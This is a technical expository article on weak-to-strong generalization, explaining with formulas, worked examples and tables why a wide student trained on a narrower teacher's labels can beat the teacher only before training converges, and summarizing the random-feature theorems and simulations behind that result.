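# Weak-to-strong gains that exist only before training converges: the provable results and what they imply

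## Background: training a student on a weaker model's labels

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a machine learning model trained only on a weaker model's outputs becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Research on it uses two training stages. First, a small model, the teacher, learns from true labels. Then a larger model, the student, learns only from inputs labeled by the teacher. These labels, called pseudo-labels, are the teacher's predictions, including its mistakes.

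Most of the theory concerns regression, where the target is a function that assigns a number to every input. A model's error is the mean squared difference between its predictions and the target on fresh inputs. Theorists usually scale the target so that a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) defines the weak-to-strong gain as the teacher's error minus the student's, so the gain is positive when the student is better.

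The misfit is the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's. Training reduces the misfit, but the gain depends on the error, which isn't measured during training. If the misfit on fresh inputs reaches zero, the student makes the same predictions as the teacher, so it has the same error and there is no gain. A student that beats its teacher therefore has to disagree with it somewhere, and mostly where the teacher is wrong.

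In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) found the effect in language models. They fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family on labels from much smaller models, and the students outperformed their teachers in almost every pairing. They compared the teacher's performance with that of the same strong model trained on true labels, and reported the share of this gap that the student closed, which they called the performance gap recovered. They noted that the effect had no obvious cause, saw signs that the length of training mattered, and called for an explanation of when and why it occurs.

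Burns and colleagues reasoned that with unlimited data, a strong model fitted to a weak model's labels should imitate the weak model perfectly. An online essay that shares their title, *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), argues in Bayesian terms that if the strong model's hypotheses include the weak model's, enough data should teach it to imitate. The essay also describes an exception, in which a weak model is split evenly between "always heads" and "always tails". Labels drawn from it one flip at a time look like a fair coin, but a larger model that contains both hypotheses may not contain the fair-coin hypothesis. The simplest mathematical models of the subject rule out this exception because the student can match the teacher's function arbitrarily closely, which leaves open why the student would ever be better than the teacher.

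### Training time and where it ends

Gradient descent changes a model's weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. Gradient flow is the limit as the step size goes to zero, with a continuous time t replacing the step count. For example, a thousand steps of size 0.01 and ten thousand steps of size 0.001 both approximate the flow at t = 10. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, treat gradient descent as a numerical approximation to the flow, with an error that vanishes as the steps shrink.

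Early stopping means ending training at a finite t, before the training loss reaches its minimum. For example, a run might be stopped at t = 10 when its loss would still be falling at t = 1,000. If the weights start at zero, stopping earlier leaves them closer to zero, so Ali and colleagues describe a smaller t as stronger regularization. Regularization is any restraint on how closely a model fits its training labels.

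Training has converged when the loss reaches its minimum, which need not be zero. For example, the best straight line through a scattered cloud of points has converged, though most of the points lie off it. Interpolation is convergence with zero training loss, as when a polynomial with ten coefficients passes exactly through ten points. With a ridge penalty, a term added to the loss that grows with the squared size of the weights, training generally converges without interpolating, because the penalty keeps shrinking the weights however long training runs.

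A student that interpolates its training set, reproducing all 500 of its pseudo-labels, can still differ from the teacher on new inputs, so zero training loss does not guarantee zero misfit on those inputs. It does when the training set is effectively unlimited, as several of the sharpest results assume.

### Random features and kernel eigenvalues

A random-feature model is a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training adjusts only the output weights. With m units it computes

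f(x) = w₁σ(⟨u₁, x⟩) + … + wₘσ(⟨uₘ, x⟩),

sometimes with a constant in front. Here x is the input, each uᵢ is a random vector that never changes, σ is a fixed function such as the ReLU (which replaces negative numbers by zero), and the wᵢ are the trainable weights. A network with 100 units of this kind is a linear regression on 100 random measurements of the input.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu et al., 2025) uses this model for both teacher and student. The student has many more random units than the teacher but draws them from the same distribution, so it has no pretraining or special knowledge. The teacher gets unlimited true labels and reaches the lowest error its units allow, so all its mistakes come from having too few units. The student starts with every output weight at zero and trains on unlimited teacher-labeled inputs. In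 the analysis, its width goes to infinity.

With squared loss on fixed features, this training problem is linear and splits into directions that evolve independently. Each direction is an eigenfunction of the kernel K(x, x′), which is the product of a random unit's outputs on x and x′, averaged over all possible units. Any predictor is a sum of these eigenfunctions, each multiplied by a coefficient. The eigenvalue λ of each eigenfunction sets how fast a wide student learns it.

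For a ReLU network with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the directions are the spherical harmonics, which are the sphere's equivalent of sine waves on a circle. They are grouped by degree, with linear functions at degree 1, quadratic ones at degree 2, and so on. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, state that in d dimensions the eigenvalue for a fixed degree k is of order 1/d^(k+1), except for odd degrees from 3 upward, where it is zero. In 100 dimensions, a wide student therefore learns a linear function on the order of 100 times faster than a quadratic one.

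### The learning-fraction formula

Most of the subject rests on one formula. From a zero start, a very wide student at time t has learned the fraction

1 − exp(−λt)

of the teacher's component in a direction with kernel eigenvalue λ. Written out for the whole predictor,

student at time t = Σₖ (1 − exp(−λₖt)) bₖ eₖ(x),

where eₖ is the k-th direction, λₖ its eigenvalue, bₖ the teacher's coefficient in that direction and t the training time. The true target appears nowhere in it.

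To prove this, let a(t) be the student's coefficient in one direction and b the teacher's. Projecting the gradient flow onto that direction gives da/dt = λ(b − a), so the coefficient moves toward the teacher's at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. With a(0) = 0, the solution is a(t) = (1 − exp(−λt))b. Oliveira and Paquette put a factor of one half in front of the loss to make the exponent exactly λt; other conventions only rescale time. Ali and colleagues show that the same fraction applies to ordinary least squares, with the variance of the data along a direction in place of λ, so the student is slowest to learn directions in which the data hardly vary.

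For example, if two directions have eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, then at t = 5 the student has learned 99.3% of the teacher's component in the fast direction and 4.9% in the slow one. The student reaches 99.3% in the slow direction only at t = 500.

To see how these fractions translate into errors, suppose in an invented example that the target lies wholly in the fast direction, with coefficient 1, and that the teacher has a single unit mixing the fast and slow directions in the ratio 3 to 1. The teacher's best possible fit then has coefficients 0.9 and 0.3, and its error is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. The spurious 0.3 in the slow direction accounts for 0.09 of that error.

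| Time t | Learned, fast direction | Learned, slow direction | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.000 | −0.900 |
| 1 | 63.2% | 1.0% | 0.186 | −0.086 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 4.9% | 0.011 | 0.089 |
| 100 | 100% | 63.2% | 0.046 | 0.054 |
| 500 | 100% | 99.3% | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| ∞ | 100% | 100% | 0.100 | 0 |

The stopping window is the range of training times at which the student's error is below the teacher's by a stated amount, so its length depends on the amount chosen. In this example, the student's error is at most half the teacher's from about t = 2 to about t = 110, but it is below the teacher's, even if only slightly, at every finite time after about t = 1.4.

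The formula assumes squared loss, a start at zero, a very wide student with a fixed first layer, and unlimited pseudo-labeled inputs. It does not guarantee a gain by itself. If the teacher's mistakes had been in the fast direction and the truth in the slow one, a student stopped early would have learned mostly the mistakes.

### Three meanings of a lost gain

Papers on the subject often report that a gain disappears or fails, and the phrase covers three different outcomes.

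The gain can shrink to zero, as it does in the table. Medvedev and colleagues also saw this in simulations with 32-dimensional inputs, a student of 16,384 units and teachers of 16 to 256 units. The student had much lower error than the teacher at a suitable stopping time, but it mimicked the teacher and had the same error when trained to convergence. Oliveira and Paquette's formula for the student's error behaves the same way, equaling 1 at the start and the teacher's error at infinite time.

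The student can also end up worse than the teacher. Under the learning-fraction formula, the student converges to the teacher, so ending up worse requires limited data or a different kind of training. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) studied classification with a linear convolutional network as teacher and a two-layer ReLU convolutional network as student. With plentiful pseudo-labels, the student's test accuracy first rose to nearly perfect, but further training often lowered it to the teacher's level or below. They observed this decline in experiments but did not prove it. In a separate test on altered images of handwritten digits, a student with 500 training examples averaged 84.62% accuracy, compared with the teacher's 86.06%. That shortfall is weak evidence, since the student's accuracy had a standard deviation of almost 4 points over five runs.

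In the remaining case, no gain ever appeared. When Oh and colleagues gave the student only 75 synthetic examples, it fitted every pseudo-label, but its test accuracy stayed close to the teacher's 85.1%. If researchers measure accuracy only at the end of training, they can't distinguish this outcome from a gain that appeared and then disappeared. The distinction matters in practice because stopping training earlier can help only if a gain appeared at some point.

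Oliveira and Paquette use the term "weak-to-strong generalization" only when the ratio of the student's error to the teacher's falls as a power of the input dimension. A student that cut its teacher's error by a third whatever the input dimension would have a positive gain in the ordinary sense but would not meet their definition.

### Two views of what the student needs

The literature has two views of these outcomes. One is that training must be stopped early. Medvedev and colleagues call early stopping essential in their setting because the student is more expressive than the teacher and would replicate the teacher's mistakes without it. Oliveira and Paquette reach the same conclusion about prolonged training in the same setting.

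On the other view, a fully trained student can beat its teacher, provided that something else keeps it from copying the teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi give teacher and student the same capacity, train both to convergence with no ridge penalty, and rely on the number of pseudo-labels to limit copying. Their student beats the teacher when that number lies in a suitable range and does worse than the teacher outside it. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a ridge penalty can produce a gain by letting the student compensate for a teacher that had too little regularization. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, use no ridge penalty and explain the gain as a reduction in variance, the part of the error due to the particular training sample drawn.

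In Oh and colleagues' experiments with convolutional networks, a student trained on 2,000 pseudo-labeled examples outperformed its teacher at the end of training, while one trained on 20,000 performed best early and then declined.

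## The case for stopping early: why a student that can copy its teacher ends up copying it

If the student can represent the teacher's function and is trained on unlimited pseudo-labels with no penalty on its weights, the training loss is lowest when its predictions match the teacher's exactly. Gradient flow approaches that point as training continues. At convergence, the student therefore has no gain over the teacher. Any gain has to appear earlier in training, and keeping it requires stopping before convergence.

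The learning-fraction formula turns this into a one-line proof. Let cₖ be the true target's coefficient in direction k and bₖ the teacher's. Then

student's error at time t = Σₖ ((1 − exp(−λₖt)) bₖ − cₖ)².

As t grows, every learned fraction with a positive eigenvalue tends to 1, and the sum tends to the teacher's error, Σₖ (bₖ − cₖ)². This happens regardless of how good the teacher is or where its mistakes lie.

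A similar constraint holds for students and teachers of any architecture. By the triangle inequality, the square roots of their errors differ by at most the square root of the misfit. For example, if the teacher's error is 0.10 and the misfit on fresh inputs has fallen to 0.0001, the student's error must be between about 0.094 and 0.106.

All of this concerns the end of training. It doesn't establish whether the student was ever better than the teacher before then, which is much harder to prove. Medvedev and colleagues say the difficulty is in showing that a significant portion of the teacher's error lies in directions the student learns slowly.

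### What the copying argument assumes

A student can copy its teacher from little data. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, studied a linear classifier whose weights start at zero and which is trained on the probabilities that another linear classifier assigns. They proved that the student recovers the teacher's weights exactly when there are at least as many training examples as input dimensions. They extended this result to deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together, under some conditions on the starting weights.

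Distillation usually means training a small model to imitate a larger one, so Phuong and Lampert counted exact recovery of the teacher as a success. They measured the student's error against the teacher's labels rather than the true labels. In weak-to-strong training, the same theorem means that the student copies all of its teacher's mistakes.

With fewer examples than dimensions, the student converges to the projection of the teacher's weights onto the span of the data, because every gradient step lies in that span. Zeinalpour and Najafi avoid the copying argument in this way by limiting the number of pseudo-labels. They also cite language-model experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding teacher-labeled examples eventually drove the gain toward zero, even when the student had far more capacity than the teacher. This is what we would expect from the copying argument as the data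 limit loosens.

A better starting point doesn't change where training ends. If the student's coefficient in some direction starts at a₀ instead of zero, the same differential equation gives

a(t) = b + exp(−λt)(a₀ − b),

so the influence of the start fades exponentially. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) gives the corresponding result for linear classifiers trained on a finite dataset. The student converges to its starting weights plus the projection of the teacher-student gap onto the span of the data. If the data span every direction, the student copies the teacher from any start. If they don't, the starting weights survive in the missing directions, and so does anything useful that pretraining put there.

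The assumption that the student can represent the teacher also matters, because a student never learns a direction whose eigenvalue is zero. ReLU units have zero eigenvalues at odd degrees from 3 upward, and Oliveira and Paquette show that tanh units have them at every even degree. A wide tanh student with a ReLU teacher would therefore learn only the teacher's linear part. If the true function were linear, this student would never learn the teacher's spurious constant, quadratic and higher components, so it would keep its advantage however long it trained. Medvedev and colleagues rule this out by using the same kind of unit in the teacher and the student, so that the teacher has no component in a direction the student can't learn.

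A ridge penalty also prevents copying. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that a student with a suitable penalty can have a better scaling law than its teacher, meaning its error falls faster as models and datasets grow. According to the paper, this does not hold for linear regression without a penalty.

Slowing training down only delays the copying. The online essay *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* concludes that a learner would still end up mimicking its teacher even if it treated each teacher-generated data point as weak evidence, for instance by doubling the point's odds instead of taking it as certain. Similarly, a smaller learning rate in gradient descent makes training take longer to reach the same endpoint. The essay informally proposes capping the total influence of the teacher's data, and stopping at a finite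 t is one way to do that.

### Why learning speeds have to differ

Stopping early leaves the student with a shrunken version of the teacher, and shrinking alone doesn't help. If every direction had the same eigenvalue, the student at each moment would be the teacher multiplied by a single number s between 0 and 1.

A teacher that is the best fit in a linear class has an error orthogonal to its own prediction. In other words, the average over inputs of the prediction times the error is zero. If it weren't, scaling the prediction slightly up or down would reduce the error, and the scaled prediction would still belong to the class, so the teacher would not have been the best fit. Pythagoras's theorem then gives

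error of the shrunken teacher = teacher's error + (1 − s)² × (teacher's mean squared prediction).

The added term is positive for every s below 1. A student that learned all directions at the same speed would therefore do worse than its teacher at every finite time and match it only in the limit. In the two-direction example from the previous section, the truth is (1, 0) and the teacher is (0.9, 0.3), so the teacher's error is 0.10 and its mean squared prediction is 0.90. Halving both of the teacher's coefficients would raise the error to 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.325.

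Medvedev and colleagues use a weaker property that covers more teachers. They call a predictor shrinking-optimal if scaling it toward zero can't reduce its error on the target it was trained to fit. Gradient flow started from zero produces such a predictor at every stopping time, and so does training with any convex penalty that is smallest at zero. So if the teacher trained on the full population of inputs, scaling it toward zero can't improve it, even if its training stopped early.

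If the teacher overfitted a small sample, however, its predictions can be too large overall. Suppose the truth is (1, 0) and the teacher is (1.2, 0.3), with an error of 0.13. Multiplying both coefficients by 0.78 cuts the error to about 0.06. The sharpest results require unequal speeds because they assume a teacher with unlimited true labels, which has no such excess to remove.

### The example, direction by direction

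When the student learns the two directions at different speeds, it can shrink the teacher's mistakes much more than the teacher's correct parts. The table breaks down the student's error in the two-direction example, where the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01. All the figures come from the formula, not from an experiment.

| Time t | Error in fast direction | Error in slow direction | Student's error |
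|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00000 | 0.00000 | 1.00000 |
| 1 | 0.18584 | 0.00001 | 0.18585 |
| 7.3 | 0.01012 | 0.00045 | 0.01057 |
| 100 | 0.01000 | 0.03596 | 0.04596 |
| ∞ | 0.01000 | 0.09000 | 0.10000 |

The fast column is (0.1 + 0.9 exp(−t))², which falls toward 0.01. It can't go lower because the teacher's fast coefficient is 0.9, the true value is 1, and the student has no information to correct the gap. The slow column is 0.09(1 − exp(−0.01t))², which rises from zero as the student learns the teacher's spurious component. The total is lowest at about t = 7.3, where the student's error is roughly a tenth of the teacher's.

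The student overtakes the teacher at about t = 1.43 and stays ahead, because its disadvantage in the fast direction shrinks like exp(−t) while its advantage in the slow direction shrinks only like exp(−0.01t). The gain approaches zero as training continues.

Oliveira and Paquette describe the same movement in terms of bias and variance, averaging over the random draw of the teacher's units. The bias is the squared distance between the average student and the truth, and the variance measures how much students of different teachers scatter around that average. During training, bias falls and variance rises. In the example, if a second teacher, (0.9, −0.3), is as likely as the first, the average teacher is (0.9, 0), so the fast column of the table is the bias and the slow column is the variance.

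### When the truth is in the slow direction

If the two directions swap roles, the truth is (0, 1) and the teacher is (0.3, 0.9), with the same eigenvalues as before. The teacher is still the best fit that its single unit allows, and its error is still 0.10. But the student now learns the teacher's mistake a hundred times faster than it learns the truth.

Its error starts at 1 and climbs to about 1.03 near t = 2, so for a while it does worse than always predicting zero. The error is still 0.276 at t = 100 and 0.101 at t = 500.

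The student never beats this teacher, so no stopping rule can help here. Its advantage in the fast direction, where it hasn't yet learned all of the teacher's mistake, is at most 0.18 exp(−t). Its disadvantage in the slow direction is more than 0.18 exp(−0.01t), which is at least as large as the first bound at every time.

In this example too, bias falls and variance rises. Averaged over the teacher and its mirror image (−0.3, 0.9), the student's bias drops from 1 to 0.01 while its variance grows from 0 to 0.09. The two cross near t = 150, where the student's error is 0.18, well above the teacher's, so a crossing doesn't guarantee a gain. For the student to beat the teacher, the bias has to fall before the variance has risen very far, which depends on whether the truth lies in directions that the student learns quickly.

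Medvedev and colleagues exclude the reversed case by assuming that the true function lies entirely in the K directions with the largest eigenvalues. Any component the teacher has in the slower directions is then an error. A narrow teacher generally makes such errors because its few random units don't line up with the student's directions, so fitting even a simple target with them produces some component in every direction.

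Their bound on the student's error follows the same bookkeeping as the table. With the target scaled to size 1 and training stopped at time T, the directions that carry the truth add at most

exp(−λ_K T) / (2 − exp(−λ_K T))

to the teacher's error, where λ_K is the smallest eigenvalue among them. In a slower direction with eigenvalue λ, the student retains at most λ²T² of the teacher's squared coefficient. The first quantity is small if λ_K T is large and the second if λT is small, so a clear gap between the eigenvalues leaves room for a T that satisfies both. In the original example, the bound at T = 7.3 comes to 0.0108, close to the exact 0.0106.

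The bound is useful only if most of the teacher's error lies in the slow directions. In the original example, the share is 90% because of the numbers chosen. For a teacher with random units, this condition has to be proved, which Medvedev and colleagues identified as the hard part.

### How the gain ends

The formula also determines whether the student's error reaches the teacher's from below, as in the first example, or from above, as in the second. Write rₖ = exp(−λₖt) for the fraction of direction k that the student has yet to learn. Subtracting the student's error from the teacher's and expanding the squares gives

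gain at time t = 2 Σₖ rₖ bₖ(bₖ − cₖ) − Σₖ rₖ² bₖ².

The second sum is the misfit, and it always counts against the student. The first sum can have either sign. The product bₖ(bₖ − cₖ) is positive where the teacher overshoots the truth, meaning its coefficient is too large in magnitude or has the wrong sign, and negative where the teacher undershoots. For a best-fit teacher, orthogonality makes these products add up to zero, so the overshoots and undershoots cancel. If the speeds are also equal, the first sum is zero and only the misfit remains, which is the earlier result about shrinking.

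Late in training every rₖ is small and its square is far smaller, so the misfit becomes negligible next to the first sum. Within that sum, the direction with the smallest eigenvalue dominates, because its rₖ shrinks most slowly. The late gain is therefore approximately 2r b(b − c) for the slowest direction in which the teacher has any component. If the teacher overshoots there, the student's error approaches the teacher's from below. If it undershoots, the approach is from above. (Where several directions share the smallest eigenvalue, the sum of their products decides, and if that is exactly zero the smaller terms do.)

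In the first example, the product in the slow direction is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The predicted gain at t = 500 is 2 × 0.0067 × 0.09, or about 0.0012, which matches the exact value. In the reversed example, the product is 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.09, and the student trails by a similar amount at t = 500.

With three directions, a student can pull ahead of its teacher, fall behind and then draw level. Suppose the target is (7, 0, 4) and the teacher is (6, 3, 1). The directions are listed from fast to slow, and their eigenvalues are far apart. This teacher is the best fit that a single unit with those proportions can achieve. Dividing each error by 65, the squared size of the target, puts the errors on the usual scale.

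| Directions learned so far | Student's coefficients | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | −0.71 |
| Fast | (6, 0, 0) | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Fast and middle | (6, 3, 0) | 0.40 | −0.11 |
| All three | (6, 3, 1) | 0.29 | 0 |

The student is briefly ahead after learning the fast direction. It then falls behind because it learns the teacher's mistake in the middle direction before it learns anything true in the slow one. If training ended at this third stage, it would seem to have made the student permanently worse than its teacher, although more training would bring the two level. Oliveira and Paquette found a related problem in random-feature networks, where different parts of a target spread over fast and slow directions can require incompatible stopping times.

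Suppose, as Medvedev and colleagues assume, that the truth lies wholly in the fastest K directions. The correct coefficient in every slower direction is then zero, so anything the teacher has there is error, and the student has less of it at every finite time. Any deficit the student has in the first K directions shrinks at least as fast as exp(−λ_K t), which is faster than its advantage in a slower direction shrinks. So if the teacher has some component in a slower direction that the student can learn, the student's error is eventually lower than the teacher's and stays lower, though the gap tends to zero.

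## The random-feature theorems and the limit on the gain

If the truth lies wholly in the directions that a student learns fastest, the student's error eventually falls below its teacher's, but the difference may be tiny. Early stopping removes only the part of the teacher's error that lies in directions the student learns slowly. If that part were 1% of the error, early stopping would cut the error by at most 1%. Medvedev and colleagues proved that when a teacher has enough random units, nearly all of its error lies in these slow directions, so stopping at the right time removes most of it. They also proved a limit on the gain: at every stopping time, the student's error is at least three quarters of the square of the teacher's error.

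### What each assumption removes

Fitting the teacher's m output weights to the whole population of inputs removes the errors that would come from training it on a finite sample.

Medvedev and colleagues start with a student trained by stochastic gradient descent on one fresh input per step. Because pseudo-labels are unlimited, the steps can be arbitrarily small, and the training path approaches gradient flow. Making the student infinitely wide also removes the effect of randomness in its units, because their average converges to a fixed kernel and the learning-fraction formula becomes exact. The results extend to students of finite width if the width is large enough.

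The student starts at zero and its units come from the same distribution as the teacher's, so it has no prior knowledge to draw on. When it beats its teacher in this setting, it does so because it is wider and stops training at the right time.

The assumption that the truth lies in the K directions with the largest eigenvalues matters most, because it limits the theorems to targets that suit the order in which the student learns.

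### Where the teacher's mistakes lie

With a single teacher unit, we can calculate how the error divides between fast and slow directions. Suppose the truth has length 1 and points along the fast axis, and the unit lies at an angle θ to it. The best fit is the projection of the truth onto the unit's line, with coefficients (cos²θ, sin θ cos θ). The teacher's squared error is sin²θ, made up of sin⁴θ in the fast direction and sin²θ cos²θ in the slow one, so the slow direction accounts for a fraction cos²θ of the error.

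A better-aligned unit therefore has a smaller error, and early stopping can remove a larger share of it. In the running example, cos²θ is 0.9, which matches the 90% slow share found earlier.

For a teacher with many units, Medvedev and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call the teacher-student feature alignment, κ. Choose a number S, at least as large as K, and call the first S directions fast and the rest slow. Let A be the m × m matrix whose entry (i, j) is the inner product of the fast parts of units i and j, and let B be the same matrix for the slow parts. If the output weights are u, the network's fast part has mean square uᵀAu and its slow part has mean square uᵀBu. Then

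κ = 1 / (1 + R), where R is the largest value of uᵀBu / uᵀAu.

The maximum is over nonzero weight vectors in the column space of A, which excludes combinations with no fast part. κ is the fast fraction of the least favorable combination. With one unit at angle θ, R is tan²θ, so κ is cos²θ, which is also the slow share of the error.

The general proof breaks the problem into many copies of this one-unit picture. There is one copy for each angle between the space of functions the teacher can produce and the space of fast functions. In each copy, the slow share of the error is the squared cosine of the angle. None of these shares is below κ, so

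sum of the teacher's squared slow coefficients ≥ κ × teacher's error.

This step needs the fast parts of the teacher's units to span all S fast directions, so the teacher must have at least S units.

Medvedev and colleagues state that κ equals the smallest of the squared cosines, but κ can be lower. For example, with two units whose fast and slow parts are (1, 1) and (1, 0), the squared cosine is 1 because the second unit represents the fast direction exactly, but the definition of κ gives 0.8. The theorem still holds because it only requires that κ not exceed the smallest squared cosine.

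### The general bound

Let L be the teacher's error, and scale the truth to have mean square 1. For a student stopped at time T, the main theorem can be written as

student's error ≤ (1 − κ)L + κ(λ_{S+1}T)²L + exp(−λ_K T) / (2 − exp(−λ_K T)).

Here λ_K is the smallest eigenvalue among the directions that carry the truth, and λ_{S+1} is the largest eigenvalue among the slow directions. The bound holds for every S that meets the conditions, so we can choose the S that gives the smallest bound.

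The term (1 − κ)L accounts for the teacher's mistakes in the fast directions, which the student learns along with the truth and which early stopping can't remove. The term with (λ_{S+1}T)² accounts for the mistakes in the slow directions that the student has picked up by time T. The last term is the error from stopping before the student has fully learned the truth, and it doesn't depend on the teacher.

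In the running example, κ is 0.9 and the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01. At T = 7.3, the three terms are 0.0100, 0.0005 and 0.0003, so almost all of the remaining error is a fast mistake.

The proof treats each direction separately. In a direction that carries the truth, let c be the true coefficient, Δ the teacher's mistake and r = exp(−λT) the fraction still unlearned. The student's mistake is (1 − r)Δ − rc. This is a weighted average of Δ/(1 − r) and −c/(2 − r), with weights (1 − r)² and 2r − r². Squaring is convex, so the square of the average is at most the average of the squares:

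((1 − r)Δ − rc)² ≤ Δ² + r c² / (2 − r).

Between directions K and S, the target is zero and the student learns a shrunken copy of the teacher's error, so it does no worse than the teacher. Beyond S, the inequality 1 − exp(−λT) ≤ λT limits how much of the teacher's error the student learns. Summing over the directions and using κ to bound the teacher's error in the slow directions from below gives the theorem.

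Medvedev and colleagues exploit a gap between the eigenvalues by setting T = (1/λ_K) log(1/δ) for a small δ, which brings the error from unlearned truth below δ. The leakage factor is then the square of (λ_{S+1}/λ_K) log(1/δ). With δ = 0.001, this factor is about 0.005 if λ_{S+1} is one hundredth of λ_K, but about 12 if λ_{S+1} is half of λ_K. In the second case, the bound is worse than the teacher's own error.

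The student can outperform the teacher even when the bound is too loose to show it. If we change the eigenvalues in the running example to 1 and 0.5, the bound stays above the teacher's error of 0.10 for every T, but the exact formula gives a student error of about 0.075 near t = 2.8.

### Why many random units help

Everything so far applies to any teacher that fits the truth as well as its units allow, whether or not the units are random. Medvedev and colleagues use the randomness to show that κ is close to 1.

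Across random draws, a unit's coefficient in one direction is uncorrelated with its coefficient in any other. The products of each unit's fast and slow coefficients therefore mostly cancel when added over m units, and their sum grows only like √m. The sum of the squared fast coefficients grows like m. The ratio R divides the square of the first sum by the square of the second, so it shrinks like m/m², or 1/m.

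With high probability, this gives

1 − κ ≤ constant × V_fast × V_slow × (log m)² / (λ_S² m),

where V_fast and V_slow are the sums of the eigenvalues over the fast and slow directions. A wider teacher can combine its units so that their fast parts add up and their slow parts largely cancel. It still makes mistakes, but nearly all of them are slow.

Widening the teacher reduces its own error, so the gain, measured as the difference between the teacher's and student's errors, shrinks even as the student removes a larger share of the teacher's error. If the teacher's error falls from 0.10 to 0.01 and the student's falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the gain drops from 0.09 to 0.0099, but the share removed rises from 90% to 99%. Medvedev and colleagues state their results in terms of the performance gap recovered, which tends to 1 here, and powers of the teacher's error L, which distinguish a student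 error of L^1.1 from one of L².

### ReLU networks: a power of 1.49

For ReLU networks, the inputs and the first-layer weights are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. The target is a linear function plus an even polynomial of degree at most k, where k is even. If the teacher has at least on the order of d^(2k) units, a suitable stopping time gives, with probability at least 1 − 3/m,

student's error ≤ constant × ((log m)² + (log L)²) / √m × L.

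The constant depends on d and k. As the teacher gets wider, the student's error becomes a vanishing fraction of the teacher's.

The factor is 1/√m rather than 1/m because the eigenvalue gap is limited. In a fixed dimension, the eigenvalues at the target's highest degree and at the next degree differ by a fixed ratio, so if the slow directions began right after the target's, the leakage wouldn't vanish as the teacher grew. The proof therefore lets S grow with m. A larger S slows the leakage but weakens the guarantee on κ, which has λ_S² in the denominator. The two effects balance when λ_S² is about 1/√m, and each then contributes about L/√m, up to logarithmic factors.

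To turn this into a power of L, Medvedev and colleagues need to know that the teacher's error doesn't fall too fast as m grows. For this they assume Gaussian universality, meaning that replacing the eigenfunctions' values with Gaussian random variables of matching variance leaves the expected error unchanged. They cite empirical support from several settings but don't prove it for this network. For d above 200, the assumption implies that L is at least of order 1/m^1.02. Then 1/√m is at most of order L^0.49, so the student's error is at most of order L^1.49, up to logarithms.

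The exponent approaches 1.5 in higher dimensions, and Medvedev and colleagues expected even that to be an underestimate. Oliveira and Paquette later raised it to 2, also under a universality assumption. The result that the ratio of the errors vanishes doesn't depend on universality, but every stated exponent for ReLU networks does.

### Linear networks: a power of 2

Medvedev and colleagues avoid the universality assumption by using units that output ⟨uᵢ, x⟩ with no nonlinearity. Such a network computes only linear functions, and with m units its coefficient vector lies in the span of m random vectors. With fewer units than input dimensions, the teacher can't represent most linear functions exactly. The first-layer weights are Gaussian, so the features have exactly the distribution that had to be assumed in the ReLU argument. Learning speeds differ because the inputs vary more along some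 coordinates than along others.

In the main example, the first k coordinates have variance 1 and the other d − k have variance (d − k)^(−2/3). The target depends only on the first k. The teacher has (d − k)^(2/3) units, d has to exceed k plus a constant times k³, and the student trains for a time of order log m. With probability at least 0.99,

student's error ≤ k × L², up to logarithmic factors.

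To see where the square comes from, take d − k = 1,000. The teacher then has 100 units, and each slow coordinate has a variance of 0.01. Together, the slow coordinates have a variance of 10, which heavily contaminates the teacher's units and determines how large its mistakes are. The student learns these mistakes at a speed determined by the variance of a single coordinate, so it learns the truth 100 times faster than any of the slow mistakes.

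In general, the combined slow variance in this design is √m. The teacher's error is of order √m/m, or 1/√m, and the bound on 1 − κ is of order k/√m, up to logarithms. Their product is of order kL². The leakage term is much smaller, because each slow coordinate has variance 1/m.

Both errors go to zero in this example as the models grow. Medvedev and colleagues also give a version in which the teacher's error, L, stays roughly constant while the width and the dimension increase together. For any α > 0 and a high enough dimension, they choose the slow variances and the teacher's width so that, with probability at least 0.99, L is above 0.98α/(1 + α) and the student's error is at most 100L². Because of the factor of 100, this guarantees a gain only if L is below 0.01. If L is 0.001, the student's error is at most 0.0001, but if L is 0.05, the bound is 0.25, which is larger than the teacher's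 error. The simulations suggest that the true constant is far smaller than 100.

### What the simulations found

In the ReLU simulations mentioned in the background, the student had 16,384 units, the five teachers had between 16 and 256, and the target was a linear function of 32 inputs. For each teacher, Medvedev and colleagues recorded the student's lowest error over training, a measurement that requires the true labels. They then fitted a power of L to these errors, and repeated the experiment with 16 and 64 inputs. The last column of the table gives each fitted curve's value at L = 0.3.

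| Input dimension | Fitted student's error | Student's error when L = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.76 × L^1.55 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 1.18 × L^1.85 | 0.13 |
| 64 | 1.20 × L^1.90 | 0.12 |

All three exponents are above the proven 1.49. They are only rough estimates, since each comes from five teachers, and the three curves nearly coincide at L = 0.3 despite their different exponents.

The low exponent in 16 dimensions may be partly due to the student's limited width. When Medvedev and colleagues halved the student's width to 8,192 units, the results changed most where the teacher's error was smallest, with few inputs and a wide teacher. They concluded that an exponent of 2 was plausible for ReLU networks too.

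These teachers were much narrower than the theorem requires. With 32 inputs and k = 2, d^(2k) is about a million, while the widest simulated teacher had 256 units. A large gain is evidently possible with far fewer than a million units, but the simulations don't test the theorem in the range where it applies.

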